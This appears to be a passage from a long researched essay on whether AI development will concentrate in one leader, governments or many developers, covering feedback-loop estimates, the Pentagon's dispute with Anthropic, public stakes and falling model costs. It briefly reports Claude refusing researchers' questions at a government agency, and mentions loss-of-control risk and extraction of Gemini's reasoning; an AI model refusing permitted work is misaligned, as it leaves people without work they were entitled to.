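If r is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 8.5 months and the third takes 6. If r is 0.5, they take 24 and 48 months, so software keeps improving, but ever more slowly.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of r. The last column of the table applies the formula to some of these estimates, assuming the first doubling takes 12 months.

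| Basis of the estimate | Central estimate of r | Range | Time for the fifth doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 21 months |
| Tadepalli's own estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 10 months |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 7.6 months |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.3 months |

Most of the ranges include 1, so the data don't show whether software progress would accelerate or die out. Tadepalli's figure is the ratio of two logarithmic growth rates. The efficiency of AI on fixed tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the number of research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07. A modest error in either rate would be enough to put the true ratio below 1.

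In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion requires both sufficient efficiency and AI that takes over new research tasks quickly enough. If AI did 90% of the tasks almost instantly, people would still do the other 10%, and their speed would limit the pace of research. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations.

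Cunningham and colleagues tested how strong the loop is now. They calculated that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, and its engineers reported a fourfold speed-up, which works out at about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The true figure may be lower, because the engineers probably overestimated their speed-up. However, the current effect could be higher than 9%, which is an average over more than a year, because Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing.

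#### Running out of easy discoveries

Discoveries get harder because researchers can make each one only once and tend to find the easy ones first. The estimates of r already include the average size of this effect, but that average may change. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that uses a chip at 50% efficiency. No AI could more than double that efficiency.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models what happens when research gets harder as it approaches a limit. Acceleration can start and then die out, but the progress remains. In one scenario, the self-amplifying phase ended well before AGI, yet AGI still arrived after 12.9 years instead of 24. Burtsev chose the values for illustration, so these results are not forecasts, but they suggest that even a temporary spurt might give a developer a large lead.

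#### Running out of compute

Automated researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. If thousands of them share the computers that used to serve a hundred people, most of them may end up waiting for results. How much they speed up progress then depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. Take research compute K and research labour L, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, research output is

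2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L).

Ten times the labour raises output from 1 to 1.82, a hundred times raises it to 1.98, and even unlimited labour could only double it. With an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise output about 30-fold, with no upper limit. Whitfill and Wu show that below an elasticity of 1, software progress can explode only if each discovery makes the next proportional improvement easier. They find that condition fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

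The elasticity estimates are based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changes in wages and chip prices between 2014 and 2024. The first model measured research compute directly and gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. The second model counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model each firm could run. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, not statistically different from zero, which means that extra labour is almost useless without extra experiments. Much of the difference arises because each full-size experiment costs more as frontier models grow.

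The study has only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year, and the data on research compute is weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every firm always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The earlier estimate that OpenAI's final training run took only about a tenth of its research compute suggests a very different split. An error in the assumed ratio matters little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed over time, the second result in particular could be badly wrong.

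People who expect acceleration reply that better researchers would choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. This could work for many improvements, but some algorithms only show their value at large scale. In that case Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to stall until developers have built up enough training compute. Even during a chip shortage, the single developer with the most compute could still pull ahead for as long as its money lasted.

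### What a four-month lead could become

The value of r applies to every developer, so it doesn't determine who wins or by how much. That depends on timing.

Suppose the leader is four months ahead when its new model makes its research ten times faster. The follower continues at the old speed and needs four months to reach the point where the leader sped up. In those four months the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old speed, so its lead over the follower grows from four months to 40.

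The next table shows the gap a year after the leader speeds up, for three different followers.

| What the follower does | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap, in months of old-speed progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never speeds up | 120 | 8 | 112 |
| Speeds up tenfold after four months | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| Copies the leader's work with a one-month delay | 120 | 110 | 10 |

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that once AI does the research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. The second row shows why this doesn't follow. A follower that goes through the same stages four months later stays four months behind, but the gap in capability grows only if the leader keeps accelerating. It stays the same if the leader's speed is constant and shrinks if the leader slows down.

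#### Leaks and imitation

Rivals can draw on the leader's discoveries by hiring its employees or by training their own models on the answers of the leader's model, a method known as distillation. Spies can also steal a model's parameters. A RAND report on the durability of early leads in AGI describes the view that followers will invest and imitate until most of the leader's advantage is gone.

The third row of the table supports this view to some extent, since copying reduces the gap from 112 months to 10. But ten months of progress may still matter a great deal, and the gap stays that small only if the delay is short. Distillation requires access to the model, which a developer can refuse. A thief who steals the parameters still needs chips to run them, and with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of the AI researcher.

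#### Rivals that speed up too

Competitors have their own AI researchers and may be able to benefit from them without the leader's exact model. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers have tended to improve most in the categories where they were furthest behind, though this happened before any developer had automated its research.

Developers can also speed one another up. Suppose that each improvement at either of two companies produces 0.8 of a further improvement there and 0.3 at the other. The total is 1.1, so gains grow from one round to the next, whereas either company's gains would shrink if it worked alone. Burtsev shows that a whole industry can accelerate in this way even if no single company could. In his illustrative scenarios, an open group of three developers went from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. The fastest of three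 secretive developers took 6.1 years, and the gaps between the three widened.

A leader that keeps its work secret therefore loses what it would have learned from others. It may accept this loss if its own AI already produces most of the useful ideas.

#### Paying for the lead

The leader also has to pay for its chips. Selling access to its best model earns money, but it uses compute that could have gone into research and lets rivals learn from the model's answers. The leader also can't stop spending once it is ahead. In Zhang and Zhang's model, if a leader stops innovating, its models lose value as the technology around it advances.

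Investors could solve part of this problem. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers fund most of their spending with outside investment, so a company that convinced investors of its lead might not need to sell its newest model. It could also sell an older model and keep the best for research. The first option depends on investors staying patient, and the second on the older model remaining good enough to sell while rivals release better ones.

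### What a runaway leader would need

One developer will pull far ahead only if AI greatly speeds up its research and its rivals get a similar speed-up too late. Forecasters disagree about how likely a large speed-up is. In August 2025, the median expert in a study by the evaluation group METR gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times faster by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predictions, gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. None of these forecasts covers how far apart developers would be at the time, which matters just as much.

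The leader would also have to turn its lead in AI research into broader AI abilities before other developers caught up. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from broad ones that affect the wider economy. They expect the narrow ones to accelerate first, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster but can't as easily check whether a new medicine works or a management decision is good. A developer could therefore be years ahead in AI research and only slightly ahead in products that customers want.

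Finally, governments and the public would have to let the leader continue. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Governments would have much stronger reasons to intervene if they expected a lead in AI to decide which country dominates the world economy. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) explores how the leading country could come to control more than 99% of global output. A government that took this possibility seriously would be unlikely to leave control of the leading developer entirely to its shareholders.

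## The view that governments will take over or direct the work

People who expect governments to take over AI development, or at least direct it, think officials will come to treat the strongest AI systems like nuclear weapons. American companies make parts for these weapons, but the government never lets them own a finished one. Companies might still do much of the work on AI, but they would no longer decide what to build or who may use it.

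### Why a government might step in

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that superintelligence would be a decisive military technology, so a lead of a few months could determine who wins a war. Officials who believed this would not want a chief executive to control it alone, or rival start-ups to rush through the most dangerous stage of development. They would especially worry that foreign spies might steal the models.

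Aschenbrenner thought the threat of theft was almost enough by itself to require a government project. A private company probably can't withstand a full-scale effort by Chinese intelligence, and the state would have to help with strict vetting, secure buildings and guarded data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, asserting that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. Outsiders have no good way to check this. A government project might also leak, as the Manhattan Project did to Soviet spies.

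The forecast also assumes that governments can be slow to respond to an emergency and then act on a large scale. In early 2020 American officials played down Covid, and within weeks Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. The atomic bomb programme also started slowly. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 of funding, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. If AI follows this pattern, a government's fairly relaxed approach in 2026 is weak evidence about what it will do in 2028. That also makes the forecast hard to test before its deadline.

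Some company leaders take the idea seriously. In March 2026, according to Futurism, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AGI might be better as a government project, but that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that nationalisation would follow if AI companies both took away office jobs and refused to help the military.

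### The Manhattan Project and Apollo as precedents

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The comparison is reasonable on cost. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts 0.4% of GDP at about $122 billion a year today.

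Berg and Ho then asked what would happen if the government pooled the chips that American companies were already on course to buy. By the end of 2027, a single project would have about 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for a training run around 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Putting existing chips under one organisation would alone bring larger training runs forward by about a year. They assumed ample political support and no war over Taiwan, where most of the chips are made. They noted that developers need time for trial runs before scaling up that much, however many chips they have.

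Unlike in the 1940s, private investors are now spending on this scale without being asked. Juniewicz (2026) found in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* that spending on data centres, hardware and networking for AI was about 0.8% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026. That is twice the peak share of either the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. The government was the customer for both programmes, whereas AI developers have customers of their own, so public money gives officials less influence over them.

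Secrecy would also be harder. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the Manhattan Project, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave it effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about it. The project that Berg and Ho describe would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and could not be hidden from Congress or foreign satellites. Apollo, which was public, is the better precedent here, although a government could still keep the algorithms secret.

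The comparison is weakest on expertise. In 1939 most people who understood nuclear fission were university physicists, and no company sold anything based on it. NASA got much of its rocket expertise by taking over a team from the US Army. Today most people who know how to build a frontier model work for a few companies, which pay them extremely well. A government would have to hire them away or bring in their employers. Aschenbrenner expected the companies to merge more or less "voluntarily", and compared the result to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

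Both historical programmes also had a clear goal, such as building a bomb that explodes. An AGI project would have no such test because people disagree about what AGI is, so officials might not know when to stop or whether the money was well spent.

### Degrees of control

Most of the options open to governments give them much less control than a merged national laboratory would. The table lists the main ones, roughly from least control to most.

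| Degree | What the government can do | Who builds the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procurement | Set conditions as a customer, or refuse to buy | Companies |
| Pre-release review | Test models before the public gets them | Companies |
| Equity stakes | Share in profits and, with enough votes, influence decisions | Companies |
| Compelled priority | Make suppliers fill government orders first | Companies, partly on the government's terms |
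| Joint project | Set goals and pool chips and staff | Companies and government together |
| Full ownership | Decide what to build and who may use it | Government |

This order is approximate. A review that can block a release gives more control than a small non-voting stake, and the Pentagon has shown that an angry customer can do more harm than either.

#### Procurement and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

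In February 2026 Anthropic refused a request from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to drop its limits on using its Claude models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The military was already using Claude on classified systems. On 3 March Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions in court.

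In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, calling the designation "illegal and baseless" and an act of unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Hegseth's use of the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person".

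The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government cited as evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused requests during an operation. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

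That exclusion is still in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Vincent (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's systems by October (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

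The ruling matters to every American developer. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that officials could now use a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against domestic firms whose terms of use obstruct the government. The Pentagon can also require its contractors to remove such a firm's products from defence work, so its influence extends well beyond its own purchases.

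But the Pentagon hasn't got Anthropic to build what it wants, and a developer with plenty of private customers can survive losing the military's business. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, yet it raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November. It still supplies other parts of the government. Vetted public-sector cybersecurity teams can use its Claude Mythos 5.2 model through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports.

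#### Review before release

An executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity provides for voluntary model testing by the National Security Agency. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and security, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Companies can decline such reviews, but a separate order in June suspended access to two models.

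These events are a partial test of Aschenbrenner's forecast. He had suggested that a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system that could hack critical infrastructure on its own, would help push the government into a national project. In spring 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release, and there were new calls for nationalisation. The government responded with a voluntary testing scheme. Perhaps the demonstration was not frightening enough, since no catastrophe had occurred, but officials still passed up a good opportunity to take much more control.

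#### Public stakes in companies

The American government has been much more willing to buy shares. In August 2025 it agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for a stake of about 10%, without a seat on the board. By October 2026 it had announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them, worth around $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The value of the Intel stake had risen to as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion.

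A larger government stake in a company doesn't always bring more control. The U.S. government can veto some of U.S. Steel's decisions through a "golden share", but it has no such power through its much more valuable stake in Intel.

Public ownership of AI developers has so far only been proposed. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for the public to own 50% of the big AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund. Officials had also held preliminary talks with companies about giving up shares voluntarily, according to a Reuters column, and President Trump said he would look into it. In July OpenAI was considering giving the government a 5% stake, as Chivers (2026) reported in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*. Altman wanted the other leading developers to do the same, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Anthropic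 had reportedly held no such talks.

Trump has since told *TIME* that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, but no deal with either had emerged by early December. In a November interview, he said he would have loved a stake in Nvidia too but worried about legal problems such as insider trading, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion and a 50% stake $700 billion. Sanders also wants board seats, which together with half the shares would let the government block most major decisions. A 5% stake without votes would leave OpenAI's management in charge. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) describes a small stake as a kind of political insurance, which may cost a company less than strict regulation or a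 break-up.

That is also the main problem with it, because a government that owns part of a developer may be slower to investigate that developer. Kalash therefore suggests that a separate fund hold the shares, with few or no voting rights, and that the company get no protection from competition or liability law. Such a fund would share out some of the profits but give the public very little say in who can use the models.

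#### Compelled priority, joint projects and full ownership

The Defense Production Act lets the American government require companies to fill its orders before others. Officials invoked it more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic, and the Manhattan Project had a similar power. Berg and Ho think the government could use the act to get power equipment sooner for a giant AI data centre, and even to requisition electricity from nearby plants. The government has given no public sign that it plans to take over developers' chips in this way.

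The closest thing to a joint project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. He directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models, in partnership with companies. Although the order invoked the Manhattan Project, it doesn't merge the frontier developers or put the government in charge of training their next models.

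Full ownership has no comparable programme behind it. Even Sanders's plan would leave half of each company in private hands.

### China and other countries

China's government has more ways to direct AI companies than the US government does. Its state funds have invested heavily in the chip industry, and one set up in 2024 has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Since 2023, companies have had to register chatbots with regulators before offering them to the public. Officials also press firms on which chips to buy. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a board seat, which is more formal influence than the US government got with a tenth of Intel.

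Even so, private companies build China's leading models. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek, and Alibaba is a publicly traded company that sells to ordinary businesses. The Chinese state could probably pool these companies' chips and researchers faster than the US government could pool those of American companies. So far it seems to get much of what it wants without doing that.

Other governments mostly want to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Kalash cites reports that India may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support, including access to compute. The European Union is raising money for large public-private computing centres, and Gulf states invest through their sovereign wealth funds. These efforts could give local researchers and companies better access to compute, but they are less likely to produce the first transformative AI, because most of these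 countries lack either the researchers or the electricity for an industry on the American scale.

### One Western project or several

Aschenbrenner forecasts that a national project will happen. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most detailed examination of whether it should. It compares one project with several on three points.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, which might otherwise neglect safety to stay ahead. But it could make the race with China worse. If the United States pooled its chips, China might pool its own and try harder to steal American models. The American project might also become slow and bureaucratic. Forethought couldn't tell whether the American lead would grow or shrink.

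A single project has fewer entry points to guard and could use the government's best security. It would also be a more attractive target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. The government could instead protect a few companies separately or require them to meet a high security standard.

Forethought worries most about concentrated power. Without rivals, a single project would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, and no competitor would have the expertise to expose its misconduct. It would also work closely with the president, which would make it easier for a small group to seize control of the country. Contracts and oversight boards could limit these risks, but a government can change its own rules, while competition for customers leaves a company less choice. Forethought tentatively concludes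 that a single project would probably do more harm than good.

This comparison largely leaves out the reply that each additional project adds another chance of building a system that nobody can control. If three projects each had an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one such disaster would be 14% (1 − 0.95³). The risks wouldn't be independent, because developers use similar methods and learn from one another's mistakes. But the reply is still serious, and anyone who thinks loss of control is much more likely than a coup should give it a lot of weight.

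Forethought also argues that a single project isn't inevitable, because a second developer can enter and both can cover their costs if revenue is more than twice the cost of training. This is too optimistic when entry pushes prices down. In the simple model of competition described earlier, two developers survive only if revenue is at least four times each one's fixed cost. Forethought's stronger argument is that governments can get deeply involved through contracts and partnerships without merging anything.

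Some proposals try to keep the advantages of a large project without giving one country control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, expand if that went well, and gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Members would get access to advanced chips in return for joining. Belfield argues that this would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one state or company, but expects that building such institutions could take years or decades. That may be too slow if transformative AI arrives around 2030.

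Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers Intelsat as one model. Intelsat was an international body that ran communications satellites from the 1960s as a commercial service, with governments sharing ownership. This model suits AI better than a weapons programme does, since most of AI's users will be civilians.

### The case against state control

Adam Thierer opposes all such proposals, from outright government ownership to small stakes and profit-sharing. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Thierer argues that competition is how an economy discovers which ideas work. If the government owns part of the industry, officials have to decide which firms and technical methods deserve support, and they are likely to protect the ones they have already chosen. Thierer also fears for free speech,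 because people increasingly get information through AI systems. Broad taxes and general regulation could share the gains or reduce the risks without public ownership.

This is a good argument against stakes specifically. A tax on AI profits would raise money from every developer, while a stake in OpenAI gives the government a reason to favour OpenAI. It is a less convincing reply to Aschenbrenner, who also generally favours private enterprise. He makes an exception for technology that could decide a war, and few people would rely on a competitive market to find the best design for nuclear weapons.

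Aschenbrenner also expects companies to develop civilian uses privately once the most dangerous period is over. Boeing built bombers with the military and then used the technology in its 707 airliner. But a bomber and an airliner are different products, while the same AI model can do both military and civilian work. A government that kept the strongest models for itself would probably also keep them from hospitals and laboratories.

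### How likely each degree looks

Governments will almost certainly keep using procurement to influence developers, because it needs no new institution and often no new law. How far the Pentagon can go in doing this depends partly on whether the full appeals court rehears Anthropic's case. Some form of pre-release review will probably last, since companies have already agreed to versions of it. Compulsory review is less certain, because Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development and says that beating China comes first.

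A small public stake in at least one leading American developer looks quite plausible in the next few years. The president is interested, OpenAI has something to gain, and the Intel investment made a large profit. Public ownership has also become more common elsewhere. The Reuters column cites the historian Nicholas Mulder's estimate that governments have taken over half a trillion dollars in assets since 2020, in the first such wave since the 1970s. The main obstacle is Congress, where the Democrats who won the midterm elections want to investigate the existing deals. A 50% stake is much less likely, because it would require legislation and either a way to pay for the shares or a justification for taking them.

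Whether governments use compelled priority depends on events. In peacetime, developers can already buy most of what they need, and a government that seized their chips would slow down the companies it wants to win. If a war over Taiwan cut off the chip supply, officials would have a strong reason to decide who gets the remaining chips.

A joint project would probably need a shock of that size or a much more alarming AI system than any so far. Metaculus forecasters' 11% chance that a government project will develop the first AGI seems reasonable, though it may understate state influence because forecasters could count a company working under close government direction as a private developer. Full nationalisation is the least likely outcome in the United States, because the government would have to persuade researchers not to resign and could get most of the control it wants through contracts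 with their employers.

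## The view that many developers will be able to build it

Some people expect that hundreds of organisations will know how to build transformative AI and be able to afford it. They argue that ideas leak, that the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling, and that firms behind the leader gain by giving their models away. If they are right, a government would struggle to take over AI development, which it could do if only three or four companies were able to build it.

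A Google memo that leaked in May 2023, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", was an early statement of the view. It predicted that open-source developers would beat the large companies because improving an open model was quickly getting cheaper (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, *Old Moats for New Models*). Schrepel and Pentland also saw lively competition in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models* (2023), but wanted the law to stop a few firms from ending it. More recently, ICLE's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* argued that predictions of monopoly went further than the evidence supported.

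Goldstein and Salib deny that AI is a natural monopoly and compare it to a railway. If the cost of laying track had halved every eight months in the 19th century, a second company could have waited four years and built a rival line for a 64th of the price. They also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which looked like the obvious AI monopolist in 2017. Google had money, computers and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which its researchers had just invented.

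### What a billion-dollar model costs two years later

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example that assumes a threefold gain each year, so that a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released up to 2023, and it leaves out the later stages of training, where developers have since made much of their progress. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between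 2023 and 2025, and finds gains of 16 to 60 times a year, depending on how they are averaged.

Chips also get cheaper, by a factor of about 1.3 a year for the same computing power. Together these give

cost after t years = original cost ÷ (software gain × 1.3)^t.

The table applies this to a training run that costs $1 billion today.

| Software gain per year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
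| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | $385 million | $148 million |
| 3 times | $256 million | $66 million |
| 10 times | $77 million | $5.9 million |
| 50 times | $15 million | $0.24 million |

If Epoch AI's best guess is right, a well-funded university could afford to repeat the run after two years. Experiments might raise the total cost tenfold, to $59 million, but thousands of organisations could still afford that. At the low end of the range, the run alone would cost $148 million, and few organisations other than large companies and governments could afford both the run and the experiments.

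There are good reasons to distrust the higher estimates. Epoch AI notes that a tenfold yearly gain implies a millionfold difference between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and don't look that different in design. Better training data, some of it written by stronger models, may explain part of the gain. Followers can benefit from data written by a stronger model only after somebody else has built that model.

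Some improvements also help more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of over 20,000 times, though the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of that. If the pattern holds, a developer with few chips gains much less from the same idea than a developer with many.

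### Falling prices

Customers see the savings as lower prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To limit the effect of shrinking profit margins, they looked at open-weight models, which leave sellers little room for a markup because any cloud company can offer them. After also removing the effect of cheaper chips, they attributed about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms.

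Lazarevič's *AI měla zdražit. Místo toho začíná cenová válka* cites a more recent Epoch AI figure, a price fall of about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example of a tenfold annual fall. Suppose it costs $50,000 to reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model with the first AI that can do it. The same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the slower rate of fivefold a year, it would still cost $2,000 after two years.

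Competition has also pushed prices down. OpenAI announced Luna, a small model, in June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and cut the price by 80% on 30 July. Woolf (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. By October Luna cost 10 cents. *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (Dong-Ilbo, 2026) lists DeepSeek's cheapest service at 15 cents, OpenAI's larger GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at $4. So cheap models from followers force the leaders to respond, but the leaders can sell cheap models too.

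Customers switch readily. In one October week, Chinese models received about 48% of requests on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%. OpenRouter isn't typical of the market, since most Claude users don't go through it. But among about 120,000 companies that use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools, Anthropic's share of spending fell from three-quarters at the start of the year to about half in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*.

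Some prices are rising. The average price of Chinese model services nearly doubled between the second half of 2025 and 2026, from 6.8 to 13.46 yuan on a comparable basis (Global Times, *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom*, 2026). Typical new models elsewhere still cost almost nine times as much. An average like this can rise while any fixed capability gets cheaper, because customers move to newer and larger models. Gundlach and colleagues also found that fixed capabilities got cheaper while the cost of running the newest frontier models on their tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were bigger and reasoned at greater length.

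### Copying the leader

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, doesn't take much data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model into smaller ones. It also reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude. Google has complained that somebody prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to work out how it reasons, according to Fast Company Middle East.

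Distilled copies of R1 get worse as they get smaller. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Copies may also do better on tests than in ordinary use. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier with several times less compute, which helps a lot but probably doesn't make up for having a tenth of the leader's chips.

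Ideas also spread through people. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) reports that researchers in Silicon Valley accept that colleagues discuss their companies' technical secrets with friends. Chinese developers share more deliberately and build on one another's published models. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for others to reproduce it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, though little information about it was public. Several developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

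But researchers also move to the leading firms, which pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. The leaders can also read whatever the followers publish. Leaks therefore raise the whole industry's technical level more reliably than they close the gap between firms.

They do seem to have increased the number of capable developers. Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips (Fortune, 2026).

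### Why a company would give its model away

Even a cheap model costs millions to train. The simplest reason for a company to let competitors download one anyway is that doing so helps it sell something else. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has told students that the company doesn't make money from its models. It charges customers to run them on Alibaba Cloud, and free models bring in customers. By August 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Those developers have learned to work with Qwen and might later pay Alibaba to run it.

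DeepSeek and Moonshot have no cloud business of that size. They sell access to their own models at low prices, and the free weights act as advertising. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro costs a fifth as much as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Global Times. Cheap access can also hurt a competitor. Azoulay and colleagues, with Meta in mind, describe a "rogue" technology giant that releases models to weaken other large firms, attract researchers and improve its products in neighbouring markets. If the price of AI models collapsed, a company that sells them could lose most of its income, but one that earns its money from advertising would lose little.

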